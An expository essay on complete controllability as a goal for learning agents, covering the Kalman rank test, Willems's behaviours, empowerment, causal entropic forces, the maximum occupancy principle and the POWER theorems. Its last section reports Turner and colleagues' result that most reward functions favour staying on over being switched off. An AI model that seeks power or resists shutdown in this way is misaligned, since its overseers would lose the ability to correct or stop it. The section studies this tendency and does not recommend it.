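# Complete controllability as a goal for a learning agent

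## What it means to be able to reach every reachable state

Complete controllability, as a goal for a learning agent, means being able to bring about, on demand, anything the agent's world allows it to. A learning agent is a system, usually a computer program, that acts, observes what follows and adjusts its later behaviour. Designers normally give such an agent a task and a numerical reward for doing it, and reinforcement learning is the field that studies agents trained this way. Complete controllability, by contrast, does not specify a task. The term comes from control theory, the mathematics of steering machines and processes, where it has had an exact meaning since 1960. That meaning covers only part of what the goal requires for a learning agent.

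### A cart on a track

The *state* is a complete description of the agent's world at one moment. If an agent can push a cart left or right along a straight, frictionless track, the state consists of the cart's position and velocity. A photograph doesn't capture the state because it shows where the cart is but not whether it is rolling. In *On the General Theory of Control Systems* (1960), the control theorist Rudolf Kalman defined the state as the smallest set of numbers needed to predict what the system will do next, given its future inputs. In *Mathematical Description of Linear Dynamical Systems* (1963), he traced the idea to Newton's mechanics, in which, once we know the positions and momenta of some particles, how they came to have them makes no difference to the future.

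An *action* is a push of some strength at one moment. A *policy* is a rule for choosing an action, or the probability of each action, in each state, for example "push towards the mark when far from it, brake when close". Following a policy from a starting state produces a *trajectory*, the sequence of states and actions over time. A *reward* is a number that the agent receives at each step and learns to accumulate. In *Maximum diffusion reinforcement learning*, Berrueta, Pinosky and Murphey (2023) trained agents to move a simulated mass to a goal, with the negative squared distance from the goal as the reward.

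A designer might want to do without a reward because rewards are hard to write down correctly. Someone who wants the cart to deliver a crate of glass to a mark, but rewards only the time it spends there, is likely to get hard braking and broken glass. A penalty for jolts helps, but if it is too heavy, the cart moves too slowly. Rewards also tie an agent to one task, because a cart trained to reach one mark gets no reward for learning the way to another. *Learning telic-controllable state representations* (Amir, Langdon and Tiomkin, 2024) illustrates this second difficulty with a rodent in a maze whose rewards keep changing and a robot that has to handle objects in various ways. An agent that already knew how to get anywhere would only need to be told where to go.

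### The rank test

Kalman called a state controllable if some control signal takes the system from that state to zero in finite time. For the cart, zero means standing still at the origin. If every state is controllable, the system is completely controllable. The usual version now is that for any two states *a* and *b*, some input takes the system from *a* to *b* in finite time. *Open Dynamical Systems and their Control* (Willems, 1998) gives this as the classical definition. The two versions agree for the cart because the pushes add to the motion it would have had anyway, and one can always run that motion backwards.

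Linear systems can be tested for complete controllability without searching through possible inputs. A linear system has the form dx/dt = Ax + Bu, where x lists the *n* state variables, u is the input, the matrix A describes how the state changes by itself, and B describes where the input enters. The system is completely controllable exactly when the matrix with columns B, AB, A²B and so on up to Aⁿ⁻¹B has rank *n*, which means that its columns point in *n* independent directions.

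For a cart of unit mass, the rate of change of position is the velocity, and the rate of change of velocity is the push. With position listed first, A = [[0, 1], [0, 0]] and B = [0, 1], so AB = [1, 0]. The column B lies along the velocity axis because a push changes velocity immediately. The column AB lies along the position axis because the changed velocity then changes the position. The two columns are independent, so the matrix [B, AB] has rank 2, equal to the number of state variables, and the agent can bring the cart to any combination of position and velocity.

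One can check this by hand. If the agent pushes with constant force *a* for one second and constant force *b* for the next, the velocity changes by *a* + *b*, and the position changes by 1.5*a* + 0.5*b* on top of the distance the cart would have coasted. Any desired pair of changes gives two equations in *a* and *b*, which always have a solution. To move the cart one metre from rest to rest, the agent pushes with *a* = 1, then brakes equally hard with *b* = −1.

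Kalman also gave a system that is not completely controllable. Two components decay towards zero at the same rate, and a single input feeds both. AB is a multiple of B, so the rank is 1. The agent can set the sum of the two outputs, but one weighted difference between them decays at the same rate whatever the input.

The test assumes inputs of any size. Kalman reported that when the force is limited, all the states of a completely controllable linear system remain controllable as long as none of its natural motions grows by itself. The cart meets this condition, so a weak motor only makes it slower. A pole balanced upright on the cart does not meet it, and once the pole has tipped past some angle, a limited push cannot bring it back.

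Complete controllability is also all or nothing, but how well an agent learns can depend on how controllable its world is. A world can therefore pass the rank test and still be one where a given agent fails to learn its task. Berrueta and colleagues simulated a mass moving in a plane and used a parameter, β, to set how readily it moved sideways. The mass was uncontrollable at β = 0, where it could not move sideways at all, and controllable at every other value. Yet as they lowered β from 1 to 0.001, two leading learning algorithms did worse and worse until neither could do the task. The researchers' own method, which spreads out the states an agent visits instead of randomising its actions, kept succeeding.

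### Reaching a state and following a path

The cart can reach the state "position 0, velocity 1 metre per second", but it cannot remain there, because velocity is the rate of change of position. *Exactly realizable desired trajectories* (Löber, 2016) treats the same case, a particle moving along a line under one control force. Löber points out that no force can alter the definition of velocity, so the experimenter cannot choose position and velocity independently over time. More generally, with *p* independent inputs and *n* state variables, one can prescribe the courses of at most *p* variables, and the system's equations determine the rest. Classical controllability concerns only the initial and final states, so it does not establish whether a system can follow a prescribed trajectory between them.

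One can still ask for control over the path of the few variables that matter. Commault, van der Woude and Frasca (2019), in *Functional target controllability of networks*, distinguish two kinds of control over a system's outputs, the quantities one has chosen to watch. Point-wise output controllability is the ability to bring the outputs to any chosen values at a chosen time. Functional output controllability is the ability to make them follow any smooth course over the whole interval. They give the example of a car, which has hundreds of variables but which the driver controls with an accelerator, a brake and a steering wheel. The driver cares about speed and direction, and needs to control them throughout the drive, not just at the end. Similarly, a drug that moves some vital quantity in a patient from one level to another may do harm on the way.

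The test for functional controllability uses the transfer matrix, which describes how each input affects each output. A system passes when the rank of this matrix equals the number of outputs. The push on the cart affects its velocity through one integration over time, written 1/s, and its position through two, written 1/s². If position is the only output, the matrix has the single entry 1/s² and rank 1, so the cart can follow any smooth course that starts from its present position and velocity. The force required is the acceleration of that course. If position and velocity are both outputs, the matrix has two rows but only one column, so its rank cannot be 2. More generally, Commault and colleagues note that the whole state is never functionally controllable when there are fewer inputs than states.

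Papers define controllability differently, which can mislead readers. Berrueta and colleagues call an agent "fully controllable" when it can take any path at all through its states. The cart does not meet that standard, although it is completely controllable by the 1960 standard.

Willems objected that the classical definition of controllability depends on how one describes the system. Recording the cart's position in both metres and feet gives three state variables but a rank of only 2, so the system fails the test even though the cart has not changed. Willems therefore based his definition on the *behaviour*, the set of all trajectories that the system's laws permit. A system is controllable in his sense if, for any two trajectories in that set, a third trajectory in the set matches the first up to a given moment and, after a delay, matches the second from then on. *From Time Series to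 Affine Systems* (2025) describes this as patching any two trajectories together in finite time.

So a cart that has always rolled left can, after a delay, swing back and forth around a mark ten metres to the right. During the delay, the agent brings the cart to the position and velocity at which the swinging starts, which the rank test guarantees is possible. According to *Behavioral Theory for Stochastic Systems* (2022), the behaviour of any linear state-space system is controllable in Willems's sense if and only if the system is controllable in the usual sense.

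A past and a future cannot be joined if they differ in a quantity that never changes along a trajectory. *The Algebra of Open and Interconnected Systems* (2016) works through an abstract system with such a quantity. A physical example is two carts that can push only on each other, whose total momentum stays constant however the agent makes them push.

Of these definitions, Willems's is the closest to complete control as a goal for an agent, because it requires all the trajectories that are possible in the world and only those. However, it still describes a deterministic world.

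### When the world is random

If the cart is on a windy track, the same push in the same state can lead to different next states, so the agent can no longer choose a trajectory. It can still choose a policy, which together with the wind determines the probability of each trajectory. Berrueta and colleagues write that probability as a product over time steps. At each step, they multiply the probability that the policy chooses the action in the current state, which is the only factor the agent controls, by the probability that the world then moves to the next state.

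When outcomes depend partly on chance, an agent may be unable to reach some reachable states on demand. For example, buying lottery tickets will occasionally lead to holding a winning one, but no policy can guarantee it. The most an agent can have is the ability to produce any distribution over trajectories that some policy produces.

*A Measure-Theoretic Formulation of Behavioral Systems* (Preciado, 2026) makes these distributions the objects of control. One advantage is that a mixture of two allowed distributions is also allowed, even when the average of two allowed trajectories is not. For example, a system's next state might be the square of the present state plus the input. With no input, a system at 0 stays at 0 and a system at 1 stays at 1. The average of these two trajectories stays at ½, which the system forbids because ½ leads to ¼. But a distribution that gives each trajectory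 an even chance is allowed, because both trajectories obey the rule.

A full distribution over trajectories is unwieldy, and for many purposes a summary is enough. *State occupancy* is the share of time that a policy spends in each state, usually discounted so that earlier steps count more. The occupancy of a state *s* is d(s) = (1 − γ) Σ γᵗ P(sₜ = s), where γ is a number between 0 and 1, P(sₜ = s) is the probability of being in *s* at step *t*, and the sum runs over all steps. If the reward depends only on the state, a policy's expected total discounted reward is Σ d(s) r(s) / (1 − γ), which weights the reward r(s) of each state by its occupancy. Two policies with equal occupancies therefore have the same expected reward under every such reward function.

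Two policies with the same occupancies may still behave differently. Suppose a cart starts in the middle of a track, visits one end, returns to the middle and visits an end again. One policy chooses the first end by coin toss and then returns to the same end, while another chooses the first end by coin toss and then goes to the opposite end. On average, the cart spends as much time in each place under one policy as under the other. Preciado shows more generally that occupancies suffice for any objective that adds up step by step, but do not determine how events at different times are related. In his example, a system with a reset, two distributions have identical occupancies but only one satisfies a requirement that links separate moments, and meeting that requirement takes memory. An agent could thus produce every occupancy its world allows and still be unable to follow the instruction "go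 back to the end you visited first". Bringing about any reachable trajectory is a much larger goal than bringing about any reachable state.

### Three readings of the goal

A state is *reachable* if some policy brings it about from where the agent is now. "Every reachable state can be reached" is therefore true by definition in every world, including worlds that are not controllable. In a simple example from *Classical controllability*, the state is a single number, and the agent chooses how fast it rises, from 0 to 1 per unit of time. The number can never fall, so the agent can't take the system from 1 to 0, but it can still reach every state that is reachable from 1. If the goal were only that reachable states be reachable, every agent would meet it before learning anything.

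The goal is not trivial, because a policy can exist without the agent having it. The rank test establishes that suitable pushes exist for every target, but its result would be the same if the agent had never moved a cart. A goal worth setting has to concern the agent as well as the world, and it might concern any of three things about the agent.

Complete controllability might concern *competence*, meaning that the agent can produce a policy for reaching any reachable target. Goal-conditioned agents, which take a target state as input and try to reach it, are designed for this. The nearest formal counterpart is the "telic controllability" of Amir and colleagues. An agent has this property if a finite number of limited changes to its default policy can take it to every state that its goal distinguishes. Unlike the rank test, this concerns what an agent can come to do from what it already does.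 In their demonstration, a simulated walker had to end up in a target region. When they moved the region's centre from 2 to 2.5, one limited change to the policy was no longer enough to reach it, and their algorithm supplied an intermediate goal. The match with competence is imperfect because their states are groupings made by a particular goal, and the algorithm succeeds by revising that goal.

The goal might instead be to occupy a state from which the agent can reach as many other states as possible. Empowerment, which measures how much an agent's choices can influence its future, is the best-known attempt to quantify this. For the cart with unlimited force and unlimited time, this goal favors no state over another, because every state can be reached from every other. States begin to differ when there are deadlines, obstacles or steps that the agent cannot undo. The number that can only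 rise is the extreme case, since an agent at 0 can still reach every positive value, but once it gets to 5 it can never reach anything below 5 again.

The goal might instead concern the *exercise* of control, which means actually bringing about varied outcomes. An agent that pursues this goal keeps moving and spreads its time over many states.

A well-trained cart that stands parked has competence but gets no exercise. A cart that cannot learn gets plenty of exercise from random shoves but gains no competence. An untrained cart standing in the middle of an open track is well placed but has neither competence nor exercise. Competence, exercise and good position can also conflict. In the world where the number only rises, an agent that wants the best position should never act, while one that wants varied outcomes has to give up options to get them. An agent that wants competence and can gain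 it only by trying things out also has to give up some options.

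## How control is measured so that an agent can maximise it

The rank test gives one result for a whole system, so an agent can't use it to tell whether its next step will leave it with more control or less. To maximise control, an agent needs a number for each state. The most obvious one, the number of available actions, is only a rough measure. Othello players use such a count, called mobility, and usually do better when they have more moves. But *Empowerment* (Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv, 2005) points out that several actions may have the same result, and one action may have different results on different occasions. A hundred buttons that all ring the same bell give no more control than one button. *Empowerment* therefore treats control as a communication problem, in which the agent sends a message through the world with its actions and receives it in its later observations.

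### From uncertainty to control

Information theory measures uncertainty in bits. If a quantity X takes each value x with probability p(x), its *entropy* is H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x). A fair coin flip has an entropy of 1 bit, a choice among eight equally likely outcomes has 3 bits, and an outcome that is certain has 0 bits.

Suppose an agent presses one of two buttons, A, and a lamp, S, lights up red or green. The *mutual information* between them is I(A; S) = H(S) − H(S|A), where H(S) is the uncertainty about the colour and H(S|A) is the uncertainty that remains once the button is known. If each button always gives its own colour and the agent presses both equally often, the colour has 1 bit of uncertainty, knowing the button removes all of it, and the mutual information is 1 bit. If the two colours are instead equally likely whichever button is pressed, the colour still has 1 bit of uncertainty,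 but knowing the button removes none of it, so the mutual information is zero. Capdepuy's *Informational Principles of Perception-Action Loops and Collective Behaviours* (2010) works out an intermediate case, a channel with two inputs and two outputs that gives the wrong output a quarter of the time. Its mutual information is at most about 0.19 bits, so errors on a quarter of the trials remove about four fifths of the control.

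Mutual information also depends on how the agent chooses its actions. If the agent always presses the same button, an observer learns nothing from the lamp's colour, even when the lamp works perfectly. The measure of what the agent could do is therefore the largest mutual information that any way of choosing actions would produce. This maximum is the *channel capacity*, which in engineering is the highest rate at which a noisy line can carry messages reliably.

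Empowerment is the capacity of the channel that runs from an agent's actions to its later observations. For an agent that starts in state *s* and acts for *n* steps, it is

E(s) = max I(A₁, …, Aₙ; Sₙ | s),

where Sₙ is what the agent observes after the last step and the maximum is over all probability distributions on sequences of *n* actions.

### Two steps on a grid

In a deterministic world, each sequence of actions has one outcome, so the formula's H(S|A) term is zero and only H(S) is left to maximise. Entropy is highest when all outcomes are equally likely, so empowerment is log₂ of the number of distinguishable outcomes the agent can reach.

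*All Else Being Equal Be Empowered*, by Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv, applies this to an agent on a square grid that can move to any of four neighbouring cells or stay where it is. In two steps the agent can take 25 sequences of actions, but many end in the same cell, such as north then east and east then north. In the open, the 25 sequences reach 13 cells, so the agent's empowerment is log₂ 13 = 3.70 bits. In a corner, where moves into a wall have no effect, they reach only 6 cells, which gives 2.58 bits.

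Wind lowers the agent's empowerment. Suppose that on some fraction of trials a gust carries the agent to a random cell within its reach, whatever it chose. The agent still maximises its empowerment by aiming at those cells equally often, but the maximum is now the value without wind minus the uncertainty about where a given plan will end.

| Starting cell | Cells within two steps | Calm | Gust on 1 trial in 4 | Gust on 1 trial in 2 |
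|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open ground | 13 | 3.70 bits | 2.09 bits | 1.05 bits |
| Beside one wall | 9 | 3.17 bits | 1.74 bits | 0.85 bits |
| Corner | 6 | 2.58 bits | 1.36 bits | 0.64 bits |

An agent that maximises empowerment would therefore prefer a sheltered corner, at 2.58 bits, to open ground where a gust strikes on one trial in four, at 2.09 bits. If a gust struck every time, the agent in the open could still end up in any of the 13 cells, but its empowerment would be zero because its choices would make no difference. According to *Empowerment and State-dependent Noise*, interacting with an unpredictable agent also lowers an agent's empowerment, so simulated agents that maximise empowerment avoid colliding with each other.

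Empowerment counts only the effects that the agent can perceive. Klyubin and his co-authors put a box on the grid and gave the agent five steps. In the open, the agent could reach 61 cells, so its empowerment was log₂ 61, or 5.93 bits. When it could push the box and see where it went, its empowerment near the box rose to as much as 7.79 bits, because different routes to the same cell could leave the box in different places. When it could push the box but not see it, its empowerment was 5.93 bits everywhere. Empowerment thus combines controllability with what control theorists call observability, the ability to work out a system's state from its outputs.

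### Local, universal and task-independent

Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013), in *Empowerment*, claim that the measure should be *local*, so that an agent can compute it from how the world works nearby; *universal*, so that it applies to any agent and world that can be described with probabilities; and *task-independent*, so that it uses no goal or external reward.

The evidence for locality comes partly from a ten-by-ten maze. In five steps an agent could reach 11 cells from the worst positions and 46 from the best. With ten steps, the most empowered cells were roughly those with the shortest average distance to all the others, so looking only a few moves ahead also gave information about the whole maze. But this can fail, because a movable box just beyond the agent's horizon adds nothing to its empowerment, however much it would add one step later. Salge and his co-authors acknowledged that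 nobody yet knew in which worlds the local value would be a good guide to the global one.

Because the measure is universal, one scale can cover the sugar around a bacterium, a chimpanzee's rank and a person's bank balance, which Klyubin and his co-authors gave as examples of having options. The disadvantage is that every bit of control counts equally, whether trivial or important. They note, for example, that an animal living in the dark would gain empowerment from being able to produce a flash and having eyes that could see it, whether or not the flash was useful.

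Empowerment doesn't depend on a task, but the designer must still choose the horizon *n*, and that choice can decide the outcome. With a horizon of one step, an agent locked in a small room may have as much empowerment as an agent in an open field. If the horizon is long enough, the agent in the maze can reach all 100 cells from anywhere, so every cell has the same empowerment, log₂ 100 or 6.64 bits, and the agent has no reason to prefer one. Salge and colleagues call this the "Tragedy of the Greek Gods", after all-powerful beings who see no differences in the world that matter to them. This is awkward for complete controllability as a goal, because empowerment guides an agent less as the agent comes closer to being able to reach everything within its horizon.

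Salge and his co-authors nevertheless proposed the AI Empowerment Hypothesis, which holds that empowerment gives an artificial agent a motivation that needs no task and leads to behaviour "beneficial for a range of goal-oriented behaviour". They noted an exception for cases where a designer wants the agent in a state with low empowerment, such as parked in a narrow charging bay, because an agent that maximises empowerment will not go there. Proofs published in 2026 support the hypothesis for some simple worlds and refute it for others.

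### Fixed plans and reactive policies

In the original, *open-loop* definition, the agent commits to a whole sequence of actions and observes the result only at the end. In a *closed-loop* version, it can react to what it observes along the way. The two versions are equivalent in a deterministic world, where the agent can foresee everything it would react to, but they can differ when the world is random.

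Suppose an agent stands at 0 on a line. A gust first pushes it to −1 or +1 with equal probability, and then it may step left, stay or step right. If it has to choose its step in advance, the three choices lead to −2 or 0, to −1 or +1, and to 0 or +2. The first and third overlap at 0, so its empowerment is 1.27 bits, and it can't guarantee any position. If it can see where the gust has put it before choosing, it can always return to 0, stay at −1 or +1, or move outwards to −2 or +2. These three policies never lead to the same position, so its empowerment is log₂ 3 = 1.58 bits.

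Salge and his co-authors expected feedback to make little difference in most situations and to require much more computation, although Capdepuy had already given an example in which it increased empowerment. The reactive version is appropriate for an agent that is supposed to have complete control, because the agent can bring about "return to 0" on demand even though no fixed plan achieves it.

An agent can have maximum empowerment without having complete control. The agent on the line has three options after each gust, so it has nine deterministic policies, each with a different distribution over final positions. Three of these policies are enough to reach the maximum empowerment of 1.58 bits. An agent could therefore reach that maximum and still be unable to carry out the policy "end at +1 if the gust blows right and at −2 if it blows left".

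### Final states and whole paths

The formula also uses only the last observation. Klyubin and his co-authors noted in their first paper that the whole sequence of observations could replace it, and Binas, Ozair and Bengio (2019) built a learning method on that idea in *The Journey is the Reward*. In their version, two routes count as different even if they end in the same state.

On the calm grid, counting paths instead of final cells raises the number of outcomes of two steps from 13 to 25 (4.64 bits) in the open, and from 6 to 11 (3.46 bits) in the corner. Counting paths comes closer to measuring control over trajectories, which an agent needs to follow an instruction such as "go back to the end you visited first".

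But an agent can also record too much. If its observations include its own actions, all 25 sequences count as different outcomes even in the corner, where some of them consist of walking into a wall. The corner then scores 4.64 bits, the same as open ground. Salge and his co-authors describe this as a second way to get a flat landscape. Anyone measuring control over paths has to decide which differences between paths count, because the mathematics of channel capacity does not determine this.

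### True control and believed control

So far the agent has known which state it is in. Suppose instead that someone rewires the two-button lamp at random each night, so that the buttons are swapped on half the days. An agent that knows the day's wiring has 1 bit of control, but one that doesn't has none on its first press, because as far as it knows, either button is equally likely to give red. Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv (2008), in *Keep Your Options Open*, distinguish "objective" empowerment, which assumes knowledge of the true state, from "subjective" empowerment, which uses only what the agent can gather from its own history. Here, a single press reveals the wiring and raises the subjective value to 1 bit for the rest of the day. An agent can therefore gain control by learning about the world, without changing its position.

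The agent's beliefs may also be false. Capdepuy notes that empowerment has an exact value for someone who knows the true probabilities, but that an agent can only estimate it from its own experience. Wilson, Albarracin and colleagues (2026), in *Active Inference*, measure the capacity between a simulated agent's actions and the observations its model predicts, which is how much control the agent believes it has. An agent that maximises such an estimate may go where its model overestimates its control, for example to a disconnected switch that it believes works.

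A correct estimate does not guarantee competence either. An agent convinced that the buttons are never swapped will get the wrong colour every time on days when they are swapped. Its actions still fully determine the colour, so the true mutual information and the agent's estimate of it are both 1 bit. Mutual information depends on whether different actions lead to different results, not on which action leads to which result.

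### Potential and effective empowerment

Because empowerment is a maximum over all the ways an agent could act, it does not depend on how the agent does act. Capdepuy separates this potential from the information that the agent really sends into its future. Ji, Levine and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Empowerment*, turn the distinction into two quantities for agents with skills. A skill is a reactive policy selected by an index, Z. In place of a fixed horizon, they stop the agent at a random time, so that the probability of finding it in a given state S₊ equals the state's discounted occupancy. For a set of skills π and a starting state *s*, with each skill equally likely,

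*effective empowerment* = I(Z; S₊ | s) under π,

*potential empowerment* = the maximum of this quantity over all possible sets of skills.

In the two-step grid, an agent in the open that has learned only "go two cells north" and "go two cells south" has an effective empowerment of 1 bit, although its potential empowerment is 3.70 bits. An agent in the corner that has learned a skill for reaching each of the six cells within its reach has an effective empowerment of 2.58 bits. The agent in the corner therefore has more usable control, even though its position offers less potential control.

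Ji and colleagues illustrate the difference between potential and effective empowerment with a hill that is easier to descend than to climb. An agent rewarded for potential empowerment climbs to the top, where every trail down is open to it, and stays there. An agent that maximises effective empowerment learns skills that take it down different trails. Ji and colleagues describe the first as "being in control" and the second as "actively exerting control".

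Potential empowerment measures how much control the agent's position offers, so an agent can maximise it by standing still in the right place. Effective empowerment comes closer to measuring competence because it counts only skills the agent has. The agent doesn't need to use them, so one that knows every trail has the same effective empowerment whether it walks them or sits at the top. If the agent keeps choosing skills at random and carrying them out, effective empowerment also measures how much control it exercises.

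According to Ji and her co-authors, most methods that learn skills by maximising mutual information maximise only effective empowerment, often from one fixed starting state, although some papers on these methods call the aim simply "empowerment". Evidence that such a method produces varied skills is therefore not evidence that the agent will seek out states with many options.

### Causal entropic forces

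Other researchers have proposed measuring how varied the future is instead of how much of it the agent controls. The physicist Alexander Wissner-Gross and the mathematician Cameron Freer did this with a physical force that pushes a system towards states from which many different futures are open. In *Causal Entropic Forces* (2013), they define the entropy of all the paths of duration τ that start from the present state x₀:

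S(x₀, τ) = −k Σ P(path | x₀) ln P(path | x₀),

where k is Boltzmann's constant, which converts the result into physical units, and the sum becomes an integral for continuous motion. The force is F = T ∇S. It points in the direction in which path entropy rises fastest, and the "temperature" T sets its strength.

In simulations, this force moved a particle to the centre of its box and made a cart swing up a hanging pole and balance it. A disc too large to enter a tube knocked a smaller disc into the tube, which freed a third disc inside. Two discs in separate compartments pulled a string together, which brought an object within reach. Wissner-Gross and Freer compared the last two results to tests of tool use and cooperation in animals and suggested that the principle might be a general model of adaptive behaviour.

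The science writer Philip Ball (2013) objected that there was no real reason for the particles to obey such a force, since the researchers had simply imposed it. Wissner-Gross and Freer suggest that evolution could supply the reason, because organisms that kept more futures open might survive better. The simulations do not test this hypothesis. Salge and his co-authors regard the force as a simpler and less specific relative of empowerment. They add that the force could arise from physics alone only if the disputed principle that systems maximise entropy production followed from more basic laws, and that attempts to derive the principle had failed.

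Path entropy also does not separate choice from chance. Mutual information subtracts H(S|A), the uncertainty that remains once the agent has acted, whereas path entropy includes it. On a grid where gusts decide every move, path entropy is high even though the agent controls nothing. On the calm grid, the agent fully controls which of 13 cells it reaches, but Wissner-Gross and Freer's force is zero, as it is whenever the system and its surroundings are deterministic. Their demonstrations avoid the problem because the random jolts act only on the parts of the system that the force also pushes, so the noise stands in for moves an agent might make.

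The force also has to be tuned to each system. Interesting behaviour appeared only when the force was strong enough to overcome the system's own dynamics and τ was long enough. For the cart, τ had to be longer than the time the pole takes to swing through a semicircle. Like potential empowerment, the force favours a good position.

### The maximum occupancy principle

The *maximum occupancy principle* rewards an agent for actually producing varied paths of actions and states. Rubén Moreno-Bote and others first formulated it for agents that can see the whole state, and Mylonas and Moreno-Bote (2026), in *Belief-Based Maximum Occupancy Principle and Active Inference*, extended it to agents that cannot. When the agent can see the state, its return along a path is

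R = −Σ γᵗ ln [π(aₜ | sₜ) P(sₜ₊₁ | sₜ, aₜ)^β],

where π(aₜ | sₜ) is the probability with which the agent chooses its action, P is the probability of the next state, γ discounts the future and β sets how much varied states count compared with varied actions. An action that the agent was certain to take earns nothing. One that it takes with probability 1/5 earns ln 5, or 1.61. The agent therefore does best by varying its actions and by staying where it will be able to go on varying them.

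With β = 0, the setting that Mylonas and Moreno-Bote use in their simulations, the best achievable value of a state satisfies

V(s) = ln Σₐ exp [γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′)],

where the outer sum runs over actions and the inner sum over next states. The agent chooses each action with a probability proportional to its exponential term. A state in which the agent is dead has a value of zero, because nothing it does can vary any more.

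This makes the agent avoid death without an explicit reward for survival. Suppose it always has five actions and γ = 0.9. In a region with no danger, it chooses all five equally often, and each state is worth ln 5 / (1 − 0.9) = 16.1. If it comes to a cliff where one action is fatal and the other four lead back to safety, it takes the fatal action about one time in eight million.

The maximum occupancy principle differs from empowerment in how it treats actions that have no effect. With β = 0, an agent with five buttons that do nothing gets as much reward as an agent with five buttons that do different things. On a grid without danger, a corner is therefore worth as much as open ground, because walking into a wall is still an action. A positive β also rewards varied states, even when the variation comes from randomness that the agent did not cause, so with the same actions available the agent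 would prefer a windy square to a calm one. The principle thus measures how varied the agent's activity is, which is an exercise of control only to the extent that its actions make a difference.

Mylonas and Moreno-Bote compared the occupancy principle with empowerment on a five-by-five grid with food in two opposite corners. Agents following the occupancy principle kept travelling between the corners, while agents maximising empowerment stayed near one of them. However, the corners were eight moves apart and the empowerment agents looked only five moves ahead, so their short horizon may explain much of the difference.

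## Theorems on whether control prepares an agent for unknown tasks

The best argument for giving an agent control as its goal, instead of a specific task, is that control should help with almost any task it might get later. The AI Empowerment Hypothesis of Salge and his co-authors is one version of this argument. A proof has to specify which tasks might come up and how likely each is, and whether it succeeds depends mostly on that choice. Economists faced the same problem in the 1970s when they tried to explain why people like to keep their options open.

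### Menus and future tastes

On the simplest theory of choice, a menu is worth as much as the best item on it. A diner who prefers fish to steak should then be indifferent between a restaurant that serves both and one that serves only fish. Kreps (1979), in *A Representation Theorem for "Preference for Flexibility"*, considered people who choose a menu now and an item from it later. They never rank a menu below a part of itself, but they may rank the menu with both dishes above either dish alone. Kreps proved that, given one further condition, such people choose as if they were uncertain about their future tastes. The condition is that an item which adds nothing to a menu still adds nothing after the menu has grown. The value of a menu M is then

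V(M) = Σ p(t) max u(x, t),

where p(t) is the probability of having taste t, u(x, t) is the value of item x to someone with that taste, the maximum is over the items on the menu and the sum is over tastes.

Suppose a diner is equally likely to be in the mood for fish or steak. The dish that suits the mood is worth 1, and the other is worth 0.2. Either dish alone is worth 0.6 on average, while a menu with both is worth 1 because the diner can pick the one that suits the mood. The diner therefore has a reason to want options even without valuing them for their own sake. If we replace moods with tasks and dishes with policies, the same calculation gives the average result of an agent that learns its task and then does the best it can.

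A preference for larger menus does not reveal which tastes a person expects to have. Sadowski (2013), in *Contingent preference for flexibility*, points out that the standard formulas cannot separate tastes from beliefs about them. If days when a diner wants fish were half as likely relative to days when they want steak, but the choice of dish mattered twice as much on the fish days, the diner would rank all menus as before. The diner also might not be averaging over tastes at all. Gorno and Natenzon, in *Subjective ambiguity and preference for flexibility*, show that if a person never ranks a menu below a smaller menu contained in it, they can be described as an extreme pessimist about their future tastes, even without Kreps's further condition.

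Some people also prefer a smaller menu, as a dieter might prefer a restaurant without desserts. *Representing Preferences with a Unique Subjective State Space* (Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini, 2001) extended Kreps's analysis to such preferences. More options never hurt someone who will choose well among them, but an agent that is still learning may choose badly.

In *On Ranking Opportunity Sets in Terms of Freedom of Choice* (1990), Prasanta Pattanaik and Yongsheng Xu ignored tastes and ranked menus by three axioms. All menus with a single item offer equal freedom, since none of them offers a choice. A menu of two items offers more freedom than either item alone. Adding the same new item to two menus does not change which of them offers more freedom. They proved that the only ranking that satisfies all three axioms is by number of items.

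They also saw the main objection. By their axioms, a traveller who can only take a train has as much freedom as one who can only take a blue car. If both travellers gain the use of a red car, they must still be equally free. Yet a train and a car seem to offer more choice than two cars of different colours.

The same objection applies to empowerment, which in a deterministic world ranks positions by counting distinguishable outcomes. A hundred buttons that ring bells of very slightly different pitch give 6.64 bits of empowerment. Kreps's formula avoids the problem because a red car adds value only if the traveller might some day prefer it to everything else available. However, the formula requires someone to specify which preferences are possible and how likely they are.

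### POWER and relabelled rewards

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, measure an agent's position with a formula of the same kind as Kreps's. A task is a reward function R, which gives each state a reward, and a *reward prior* is a probability distribution over tasks. If V\*(s) is the most discounted reward that the agent can expect under R when it starts from s, then

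POWER(s) = ((1 − γ)/γ) E[V\*(s) − R(s)],

where E is the average over the prior. Subtracting R(s) removes the reward for the present state, which the agent can no longer affect, and the factor in front converts a total into an average per step.

Suppose each state's reward is drawn independently and uniformly from 0 to 1. An agent that can never leave its state has a POWER of 1/2. One that can move to either of two states and stay there has a POWER of 2/3, the average of the larger of two such rewards. With *n* such states, POWER is *n*/(*n* + 1), so a hundred states give about 0.99. Empowerment rises by one bit each time the number of states doubles, but POWER never exceeds 1. For tasks like these, the first few options provide most of the benefit.

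POWER also reflects some control that ordinary empowerment does not measure. Turner and colleagues compare two worlds in which the agent passes through an intermediate state on its way to a final one. In the first world, the choice of intermediate state restricts the final state. In the second, the agent can choose the two independently. Empowerment is equal in both worlds at every horizon, although only the agent in the second world can always collect the best reward at each stage. They suggest that measuring empowerment over whole trajectories might fix this.

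A different prior can reverse the ranking. If the only possible task is to be switched off, the off state has the highest POWER. Turner and colleagues therefore looked for results that hold for most ways of assigning rewards to states. Suppose an agent can end up switched off or in either of two rooms, and these outcomes have rewards of 1, 2 and 3 in some order. The off state gets the highest reward in two of the six possible orders. In the other four, an agent that maximises its long-run average reward does best by staying on. The count is the same for any three different rewards.

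Suppose that the possible futures after going right include a copy of the possible futures after going left. The general proof exchanges the rewards of matching states. This turns every reward function that makes left strictly better into one that makes right strictly better, and never turns two different functions into the same one. So among all the ways to rearrange any reward function's values across states, at least as many favour going right as going left. This is what Turner and colleagues mean by saying that "most" reward functions favour keeping options open. In Pac-Man, for example, a player who meets a ghost ends up in a single "game over" state, while one who stays alive can still reach thousands of others. Most reward functions therefore favour staying alive, although few of them resemble the game's own score.

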